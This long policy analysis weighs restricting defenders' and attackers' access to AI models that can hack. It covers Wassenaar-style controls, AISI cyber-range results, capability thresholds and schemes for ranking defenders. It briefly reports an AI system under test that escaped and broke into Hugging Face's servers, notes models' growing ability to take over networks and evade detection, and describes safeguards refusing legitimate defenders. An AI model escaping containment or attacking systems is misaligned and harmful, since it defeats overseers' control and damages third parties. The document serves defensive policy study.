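Saxe thinks this describes the present. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and attackers can train them further for hacking. Saxe also doubts that attackers will rely heavily on a hosted model, because its owner employs people to watch for and block them. In that case, restricting the hosted model mainly deprives defenders. Attackers don't need a standard method for checking the quality of AI tools, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders have trouble adopting the tools because no such method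 exists.

The reply is that open-weight models are still less capable during the months they lag behind. Mosk reports that on a US government test of writing exploits, the best Chinese open-weight model scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Until open-weight models close that gap, criminals who use them can't do everything that Glasswing's members can. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, and he called Glasswing "really necessary" for that reason. He and Saxe disagree about whether a lead of a few months is worth having, though they roughly agree on its length.

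The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a restriction that lasts too long or admits too few defenders. Once attackers have an equivalent model, every honest organisation still waiting for access is worse off than it would have been under open release. A short restriction is easier to justify, if the developer notices when attackers have caught up.

Theft could end defenders' head start early. An attacker who steals the model or an approved user's login gets the restricted capability immediately, and Platformer observes that Anthropic's announcement made its model a far more attractive target.

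### What defenders do with the time

If nobody uses the delay to repair anything, restricting access only postpones the attacks. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to Covid-19 in China, which suppressed the virus for about two years. Its vaccines were less potent than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so lifting the restrictions led to a large wave of deaths.

Defenders with early access have so far put it to use. Mosk found that software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they were disclosing many more. But Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month, far fewer than the ten thousand serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by late May. Many of the rest may still be unfixed, and Mosk did not observe whether customers installed the fixes that were released.

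A harder objection is that restricting access for longer doesn't help defenders who can't use the time. Apple can start checking its own code with a new model within days, whereas a port authority or a water company may have old equipment, few security staff and nobody who can supervise an AI tool. Ee and Kraprayoon accept this but argue that governments should pay for the missing tools and engineers while the restriction lasts, through a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Without such a programme, the premise that defenders can use the time holds for the large software makers but is doubtful for many of the organisations that depend on them. Those organisations still gain something when their suppliers' products improve.

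### The cost to those left out

Even if restriction works as intended, it might not be worth it. The harm avoided is hard to measure because it consists of attacks that didn't happen.

Mosk looked for a benefit in the products of the firms with access. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, with attackers exploiting about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months both before and after the launch. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, because the firms with access were now disclosing many flaws that no attacker was using. Publishing so many more flaws could have caused a surge of attacks, so it is reassuring that Mosk can rule out a doubling. A benefit may take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of that year's exploits before April.

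The drawbacks of restricting access are easier to see. In July 2026, an OpenAI system under test escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ondrejka (2026) reports in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with commercial AI models. The team had to submit the intruder's commands and exploits for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they looked the same as an attacker's. The team then turned to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, which helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

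Ondrejka acknowledges that his company sells software to military commands and has a commercial interest in looser access. The incident is still a clear case of safeguards stopping a defender but not an attacker. It also shows that companies need to get approval before they are attacked. Even Anthropic's later target of answering applications for its lowest tier in two days would be too slow for an investigation that takes hours.

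*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Talos, makes the same complaint about increasingly restrictive models. Cisco was one of Glasswing's launch partners, so the complaint also comes from inside the programmes.

Smaller defenders have fewer alternatives. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes a head start for large companies but points out that their products depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. The maintainers may face a flood of AI-generated reports without an equivalent tool. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the general point that the benefits of AI for defence go to those who can "access, afford and operate" the best systems.

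Some of the benefit reaches outsiders indirectly. Mosk followed independent researchers who earn money by reporting flaws. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They seem to have moved to code where they weren't competing with Mythos. Part of the fall may have begun before the launch, but other companies got more free inspection of their software than they would have otherwise.

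Restriction also has a drawback for everyone, because it gives whoever controls the model a great deal of power. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed in April that a private company now had exploits for almost every well-known software project. In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries more about governments, which might keep the rules on access secret and let intelligence agencies run the system. He still considers the security risks real and some restriction inevitable, so he proposes dividing authority over access among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators.

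Nobody can yet measure these costs and benefits in the same units. The case for restricting access is most plausible when a model is far ahead of anything attackers have, the restriction is short and defenders are approved quickly. It weakens as the model's lead shrinks or as the restriction or approval takes longer.

### Four ways to release the same model

A developer with a new model that is unusually good at hacking has four broad options.

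| Option | What attackers get | What defenders get | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The full model at once | The full model at once | Attackers already have an equivalent, or defenders can act first |
| One set of safeguards for all | Whatever the safeguards let through | The same | Safeguards can tell harmful requests from useful ones |
| Delay for everyone | Nothing until release | Nothing until release | The model needs more testing or better safeguards |
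| Defenders first | Nothing until wider release, unless they cheat or steal their way in | Approved defenders get it at once, others wait | All five premises hold |

**Open release** denies no one access. Saxe argues that defenders would win under it, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before anyone else sees it. For closed models, he would keep monitoring and block abusers. Mowshowitz disagrees because, if everyone starts at once, attackers "can do a lot of damage before the good guys are done patching". Defenders can't simply rush their patches, since a faulty one can itself be a disaster. In 2024, a bad update from CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

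Each argument is right, but about different software. A company can scan a new program before selling it, and so before any attacker can, even if both have the same model. It doesn't have that advantage with software already running on millions of machines. Equal access is therefore a much better policy for future code than for code already in use, which is the source of most of the danger in the months after a new model appears.

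**One set of safeguards for all users** slows attackers if the safeguards are good, but it fails to give defenders the help they need. After the June suspension, US government researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". But that strength made Fable 5 less useful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* records criticism of the model for refusing any question related to cybersecurity and passing users on to weaker models. Hugging Face's investigators had the same problem with other safeguards.

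**Delay for everyone** was tried unintentionally during the suspension. For two weeks, until more than 100 US institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, Glasswing's members could not use it to search for flaws, while attackers kept whatever tools they had. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that security experts publicly urged the government to lift the suspension. A general delay gives a developer time to test the model and improve its safeguards, but defenders cannot use the model to repair their software in the meantime.

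**Defenders first** is the only option designed to use the delay, but it can still fail if access is too narrow. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed programme makes the benefit small, impossible for others to reproduce, and dependent on one company's private decisions. It favours verified, monitored access for many defenders.

The ranking of access policies can change within a year. Giving defenders first access is the strongest choice when a model is new and well ahead of its rivals. Once attackers have something similar, the case for open release, or at least for wide access with monitoring, becomes much stronger.

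### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried before to keep security tools from the wrong people. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to control exports of conventional weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the controls because companies were selling spying tools to repressive governments, which used them against activists and dissidents.

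The definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

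Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that defining intrusion software by whether it changes how a program runs wouldn't work, because this is an ordinary software engineering technique. Microsoft's Detours library uses it to let people monitor, debug and repair running programs, and BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, used it to install itself. Researchers also need to share both samples and tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically, and the controls covered those tools. The paper proposed controlling software that secretly sends people's data elsewhere, because spying requires that step.

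In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls. It received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many said the rules were too broad, would require licences for much legitimate work, and could cripple research. Not all critics wanted the controls removed. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, submitted joint comments with others that set out the evidence of human-rights abuses and recommended ways to narrow the rules.

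The Commerce Secretary dropped the proposal in March 2016 and sought to renegotiate the controls (Hall 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). Changing the controls required every member's consent, and that December the members rejected the American requests (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*). A year later, they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and to describe the controlled tools more narrowly.

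The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021, with a licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports" that lets exporters send these tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is narrower for countries the US regards as security risks. Many government customers there don't qualify, and private customers generally qualify only if they belong to a favoured class or need the tools to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission.

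The 2013 controls had the same weakness as a uniform safeguard on an AI model. They classified tools by function, and defenders' tools do the same things as attackers'. The exception works more like differential access, since it depends on who receives the tool and what they intend to do with it. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the government does not vet each recipient beforehand. It leaves exporters to judge whether they qualify, which isn't easy. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), the law firm DLA Piper called the exception "highly fact-specific" and expected it to be useful for only a narrow set of exports.

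The episode is a limited test of restricting AI models. The controls applied to exports, so an American company could use the same tools freely at home. The United States also never put the 2015 proposal into force, so researchers' predictions of the damage it would do there were never tested. But two of the episode's difficulties apply directly to AI models. The US rules did not cover software that someone had already published, and a developer similarly cannot control an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The exception also took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original controls, whereas a head start in AI may last only months.

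## Testing how well a model can hack and setting a threshold

Before a model's release, somebody has to test whether it gives attackers much more than they already have, and decide whether the results justify holding it back. Developers test their own models, and some also let specialist firms and government bodies test them early.

### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task. The assessor hides a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to break in and return the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of these tasks at several levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

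Each task tests a single skill, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps together. The tasks are also becoming too easy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that they may be approaching saturation, where the best models solve nearly all of them and the scores no longer distinguish between those models.

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The model must explore the network, move from one machine to the next and recover when something fails. This is much closer to a real attack, but a range can take months to build and a single run can take more than a day, so AISI's published results are based on only about ten attempts per model. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

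An assessor can also have the model search real software for unknown flaws, which is what many trusted defenders would use it for. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, has an easy version of this test, in which the model looks for planted flaws in a small section of a compiled program, and a hard version, in which it searches a large section for unknown ones. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so if the model finds none, the assessor can't tell whether the model is weak or the software is sound.

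Searching for new flaws does avoid the problem that a model may have seen published flaws during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, but an assessor who saw only the 100% score would have learned little about the model's limits.

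### AISI's results on simulated networks

The Last Ones is an AISI range that simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens allowed for each. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so AISI could not tell how well it would attack the industrial equipment.

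A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

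The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with no planted route. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. A model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. It had to get the stored, scrambled password of the research systems' administrator, which would give it control of those systems.

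AISI switched off the models' safeguards and tested three of them:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's chief executive said AISI had not expected a model to beat the range so soon. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

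The test was easier than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a mistake in the router's settings let the models send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked at least two months of security updates. The network also had no cloud services or real users, which would have given the models more ways in but also more to search through.

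The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a fairly well-protected network once they have a foothold, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version of the range, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### What the tests leave out

Neither company network had people watching for intruders. Zero Energy had software that automatically blocks some suspicious activity, but no security team that could notice a 15-hour intrusion and disconnect the machine. A team might have made a large difference, because the Astra models have improved less at hiding than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, gives GPT-6 Astra 100% for simulated network attacks but only 52% for evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. According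 to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, Booz Allen says its prepared responses to AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95%. The firm sells such products, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

Testing a model alone also misses what it can do with software an attacker adds. Booz Allen scored 18 models on attacks in a live environment. Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then connected Sonnet 5 to a harness, which is software that directs a model through an attack. The result overturned the whole ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Riegler and colleagues had found something similar with their very small model. An assessor who tests a model with poor tools may therefore declare it safe when it isn't.

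The attacker's own skill matters too. AISI measured what the models did unaided, not how much they could help a human attacker. An expert who steers the model past its mistakes might do much better than the model alone. A novice needs the model to make up for missing skill, and RAND concludes that AI agents now put hacking within reach of novices. RAND also saw one model build on the progress another model had made in the same system, which saved time and money. A test that starts each run with a clean network would not measure this danger.

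A range measures only how well a model attacks, so its largest omission is how much the model helps defenders. The UK government has tried models in its own cyber defence, and DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cautions that tests in synthetic environments show only a limited part of the models' real-world value. Mosk's figures on disclosed flaws are better evidence of that value, but they exist only because Anthropic had already given some firms access.

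Test scores also don't predict what criminals will do. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but attacks had not risen comparably. By late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Restrictions may have been keeping the best models away from criminals, or criminals may not have needed them.

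### From test results to an access policy

IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers a method for turning such results into a decision. Its three approaches become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous:

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Low-risk abilities, or abilities that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use the model too, with little oversight |
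| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some high-risk abilities | Vetted defenders, with different limits for different tiers | Checks are complex and slow down honest users |
| Deny by Default | The most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a state | A select few, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without |

Under Deny by Default, a model can still help defenders who never use it themselves. In one of IAPS's examples, a government keeps control of a powerful model and uses it to run test attacks for other organisations, showing them where they are weak.

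A developer chooses between the approaches in six steps:

1. Assess what the model can do, including what it might do with better tools or further training.
2. Set a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software.
3. Assess possible users by how important they are and how safely they could use the model, and select some.
4. Choose one of the three approaches, or a mixture.
5. Plan the organisational side, such as policies and support for users.
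6. Put the technical controls in place, such as identity checks and monitoring.

For the first step, IAPS suggests using AISI's scale of capability levels, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (a human expert) to 6 (a well-funded state). If a model reaches level 5 in one area and level 2 in another, IAPS advises the developer to act on the 5. This cautious approach may overstate the danger of a model that can break into a system but can't avoid detection, though a skilled attacker may be able to supply the missing skill.

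The approach can depend on the defender as well as the model's level. IAPS illustrates this with a sample set of tiers for Manage Access. The maker of an operating system gets the model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm can use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a detailed attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. All three groups could have the same access to a weaker model, while perhaps only the operating-system maker would get access to a much stronger one.

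IAPS admits that a capability level is only a stand-in for risk. A full risk assessment would require estimates of how easily attackers could adopt the model, how well defenders could respond and how much damage an attack would do, and nobody can yet make those estimates reliably.

### What OpenAI's ratings trigger

OpenAI rates its models' hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

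Under that version, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, since a model that capable could do harm before any customer uses it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out a Critical rating. Before staff could use the model, it had to pass a check for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. OpenAI also monitors the full record of the model's work, including the reasoning it writes before answering.

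For the public release, OpenAI made the model harder to trick. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of ways around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before OpenAI launched it with a Critical rating, and said its results supported the rating. The evidence concerns the second condition, carrying out a new attack from start to finish. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, while AISI saw the same model take over a network that AISI calls hardened. The two assessors may mean different things by "hardened", and a model's rating can depend on which meaning OpenAI adopts.

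### A worked example: GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards

A developer could use AISI's results to apply IAPS's method to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The model did the work of an expert and invented techniques, so it belongs at level 4 or higher. The median cost was $168, which a criminal with little money could afford. If the goal is to repair widely used software before attackers have a similar model, the most useful recipients are the companies that make that software, and they have the staff to use the model safely.

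These facts support Deny by Default, or a strict form of Manage Access in which a few software makers and security firms get the unrestricted model. The developer could still give the public a version with strong safeguards. OpenAI's actual policy is similar but somewhat broader, since any organisation can apply for Daybreak Red.

We don't know whether attackers can already get the same result from a model that nobody controls, and this could change the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 is not far behind Sol in Booz Allen's ranking, with a score of 37 to Sol's 46. If GLM-5.2 with a good harness could take over Zero Energy, restricting GPT-6.2 Astra would mostly hinder defenders, and the developer should move towards Promote Access.

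AISI has not published such a test. It found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so on that estimate an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. The estimate is uncertain because AISI warned that its finding cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Until somebody runs the test, the stricter approach is the better choice, but the developer should expect to revise it within months.

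Testing the model against a live security team would probably change the decision less. If the team stopped the model, large companies would have less to fear, but a hospital with nobody monitoring its systems would be as exposed as before.

### Published and secret thresholds

Anyone can compare OpenAI's published definition of Critical with AISI's findings, but the US government's threshold is classified. Executive Order 14409 applies to models whose hacking ability passes that threshold, and officials use the National Security Agency's classified benchmark to help assess whether a model does.

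There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. If the tasks become public, they can end up in a model's training data, which makes high scores mean little. An intelligence agency's tasks may also contain software flaws or methods that would help attackers. A developer that knows the exact passing score could arrange for its model to score just below it. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as its budget grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so a developer could make a model look safer by testing it with a smaller budget.

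But secrecy makes the decision much harder to check. A developer can't tell whether its next model will be covered, so it can't prepare the safeguards or choose partners in time. Defenders who have to wait can't argue that the threshold is too low, and the public can't see whether officials treat every company alike. Leicht's concern about secret rules on access applies here too, because whoever sets a hidden threshold can change it without explaining why.

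Most of the arguments for secrecy concern the test tasks, not the threshold. A government could keep the tasks classified and still publish what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous, what tools and token budget it gets in the test, and what restrictions follow. To stop developers from gaming the score, the government could run the test itself with a large budget. Outside experts with security clearances could check the tasks and the scoring.

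This would be better than a fully secret threshold if the published definition is precise. OpenAI's definition is public, but "hardened" is vague enough that two competent assessors could disagree about the same model. A useful definition would specify the target network, whether anyone is defending it, and how often the model has to succeed.

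## Choosing which defenders get access first

A developer that restricts a model has more deserving applicants than places, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. It cannot admit every honest applicant, because each new member adds an account that a criminal could steal, and the strongest models take a lot of computing power to run.

### Ability and importance

IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* judges defenders on two qualities, maturity and criticality. Maturity is the ability to use the tool securely and effectively, which depends on how well the organisation protects itself and whether its staff can put a new AI system to work. Criticality is how much others depend on the defender, either because its products are widely used or because it keeps an essential service running.

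The developer first sets a minimum standard for access. IAPS suggests admitting only defenders that have a way to oversee how staff use the model, a record of resolving security incidents, and no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations. The developer can then rank those that qualify by market share, international reach and the number of businesses and governments that rely on them.

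The minimum standard may exclude some of the organisations IAPS most wants to help. For example, a small water company may have no record of resolving incidents because nobody there looks for them.

### Three types of defender

IAPS combines the two qualities into three types.

**Keystone defenders** are both important and capable. Examples include Apple, which has 2.35 billion active devices, CrowdStrike, which protects about 60% of the Fortune 500, and government security agencies such as CISA. A break-in at a keystone defender can spread to everyone who trusts it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a routine update to the company's IT-management software, and the update went to about 18,000 organisations.

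**Low-maturity critical actors** are just as important but can't easily adopt new AI tools. They include many operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

**Lower-criticality force multipliers** are skilled people and organisations that improve other people's security, such as independent researchers, universities and non-profit research centres. No essential service stops if one of them is hacked.

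IAPS would give access first to keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors, then to force multipliers. It also expects force multipliers to be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became much more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

That ordering may undervalue researchers. According to Mosk, people with no stated employer found about 53% of the software flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, while the vendors' own security teams found 4%. Many of the flaws individuals found were in minor web software, but they also found 34% of the flaws published in the products of the large firms that later joined Glasswing, before the programme began. Those firms' own teams found 13%. The true share for internal teams is probably higher, because about a quarter of the records don't name a finder.

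But most researchers find very few flaws. The average researcher in Mosk's data received credit for 0.15 flaws a month, and a few found far more than the rest. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by admitting only the most productive researchers.

### Sample access tiers

IAPS's sample tiers turn these judgements into permissions:

| Tier | Who might be in it | What they get | IAPS's reasons |
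|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of operating systems, security products and widely used software | The full model with minimal safeguards, enough to automate a whole attack | They can use the model well and keep it secure, and a breach of their systems would harm many others |
| 2 | Smaller infrastructure-security vendors, start-ups, managed security providers, researchers | Reduced safeguards: they can write an exploit to prove a flaw is real, but not plan a detailed attack on a named target | They are harder to vet, often less secure and less able to adopt new tools, and a breach would do less harm |
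| 3 | Everyone else | The ordinary model, with safeguards against requests that could help attackers | None given |

A managed security provider monitors other organisations' networks for a fee. IAPS counts the largest providers as keystone defenders, so they could move up to Tier 1.

The examples for Tiers 1 and 2 include no water companies or hospitals, so these would presumably fall into Tier 3, even though IAPS wants them to be among the first to benefit. The two positions are consistent if an organization can be a high priority for protection without getting a powerful model. In the energy sector, IAPS advises developers to look beyond the operators, whose control systems may be decades old, and give access to the companies that equip and protect them. Anthropic likewise steers most infrastructure operators to its lowest tier.

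### Four example schemes

IAPS also sketches four schemes, each built around a particular problem:

| Scheme | Who uses the model | Purpose | Closest programme in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and established vendors | Build AI tools that infrastructure operators can buy | OpenAI's partner products |
| B. Authorisation for security researchers | Many vetted researchers | Find flaws, especially in open-source software | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
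| C. Rapid response force | A small group of keystone defenders | Find and fix flaws in software used by millions | Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
| D. Adversarial testing as a service | The model's owner and very few others | Attack clients' systems with permission and tell them what to fix | Security firms that run a restricted model for clients |

Scheme A relies on governments as well as developers. A start-up can't safely try out a new tool on a working power grid, so a government could provide realistic test systems and let companies run pilots under relaxed rules.

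Scheme B could include tens of thousands of researchers, and the developer would log their use of the model more closely than other people's. Developers may worry about liability if a researcher misuses the model, so IAPS suggests that governments protect developers from that liability, provided the developers have suitable safeguards.

Scheme C came close to predicting Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the 2025 report, note that it named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members, and all three became Glasswing partners.

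Scheme D is for models too dangerous to share even with most trusted defenders, and its test attacks imitate those of a hostile state.

A developer can run several of these schemes at once with different models.

### Reach or consequences

Under IAPS's criteria, a defender is important if its products are widespread or if its failure would be disastrous. In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon separated these into two rules for deciding who gets access first.

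A developer that prioritises **reach** starts with defenders who can protect many others, such as managed security providers and cloud companies. One improved product then helps thousands of customers. Anthropic came close to this rule when it described Glasswing's launch partners as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on.

A developer that prioritises **consequences** starts where a successful attack would do the most damage. Ee and Kraprayoon warn against using the official US list of critical infrastructure for this, because it is broad enough to include shopping malls. Their civilian priorities are energy, water, transport and communications. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes might be back within hours, but a damaged water plant could take days to repair.

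The two rules overlap where many essential services depend on the same product. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agent systems depend on. Attackers inserted malicious code into it to steal login details from anyone who installed it. Ee and Kraprayoon also cite the security firm Mandiant, which found that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. Even a planner who cares only about protecting water and electricity may therefore need to give the firewall maker access first.

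### Ranking five defenders

Suppose a developer has two places left and five applicants:

- a company whose operating system runs on a billion devices
- a managed security provider with 500 clients
- a water utility that serves 300,000 people
- the maintainer of an open-source library used in thousands of products, few of them essential
- an independent researcher who reports a few flaws a month to various companies

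The two rules might rank them like this:

| Applicant | Rank by reach | Rank by consequences | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system maker | 1 | 1 | One patch can protect a billion devices, and an attacker who controlled the updates could reach them all |
| Open-source maintainer | 2 | 4 | Thousands of products would become safer, but few people would be in danger if they failed |
| Managed security provider | 3 | 3 | It protects 500 organisations, and a break-in could expose all of them |
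| Independent researcher | 4 | 5 | Several companies benefit from the reports, and a break-in would reveal only a few unfixed flaws |
| Water utility | 5 | 2 | It protects only itself, but an attack could leave 300,000 people without safe water |

The operating-system maker gets a place under both rules. The other place goes to the maintainer under the reach rule and to the water utility under the consequences rule. The utility's rank changes the most, from last to second.

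The ranking by consequences depends on details. If twenty of the security provider's clients are water utilities, the provider should rank above any one of them. If the open-source library runs inside the equipment that controls water treatment, its maintainer should also move up.

Neither rule accounts for whether the applicant can use the AI model in time. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of restricted release, early access is useful only if the defender finishes deploying its protection before attackers get an equivalent AI model and before the developer releases its own to everyone.

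The paper assumes that a defender has the same chance of finishing in any given month, however long it has already been working. Call that rate μ, so that the average time to finish is 1/μ months. If attackers get an equivalent at a similarly constant rate λ, and public release comes after τ months, then the chance that the defender finishes in time is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that attackers need six months on average and the developer plans to release the AI model after six months. An operating-system maker that needs one month on average has an 86% chance of finishing in time. A security provider that needs two months has a 74% chance, and a water utility that needs a year has a 26% chance. Giving early access to the utility would therefore be worth more than giving it to the provider only if the utility, by finishing in time,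 would prevent almost three times as much harm as the provider would. This calculation also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, which would count further against an applicant with poor security.

A sensible compromise is to give access to defenders who can protect many organizations quickly, and have them start with those where an attack would do the most harm. For example, the developer could give a security provider access on condition that it serves water utilities before its other clients.

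### Who has to wait

In practice, large American companies got access first. Ee and Kraprayoon criticise Glasswing's initial group for being weighted towards these companies, since other countries also have systems that much of the world depends on. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the early programmes than technology companies.

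The objection to giving large companies access first concerns both fairness and security. These companies already had some of the best security teams in the world, while infrastructure operators have long lacked the money, staff and time to protect themselves, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports. If criminals find the large companies harder to attack, they may turn to these operators instead.

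According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, restriction gives attackers better access than the waiting defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. A criminal group that can set up an open-weight model in a week will usually be ahead of a hospital that has nobody to set one up.

Price can exclude defenders too. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A utility with thousands of devices to check might get more protection from a cheaper model that it can afford to use every day.

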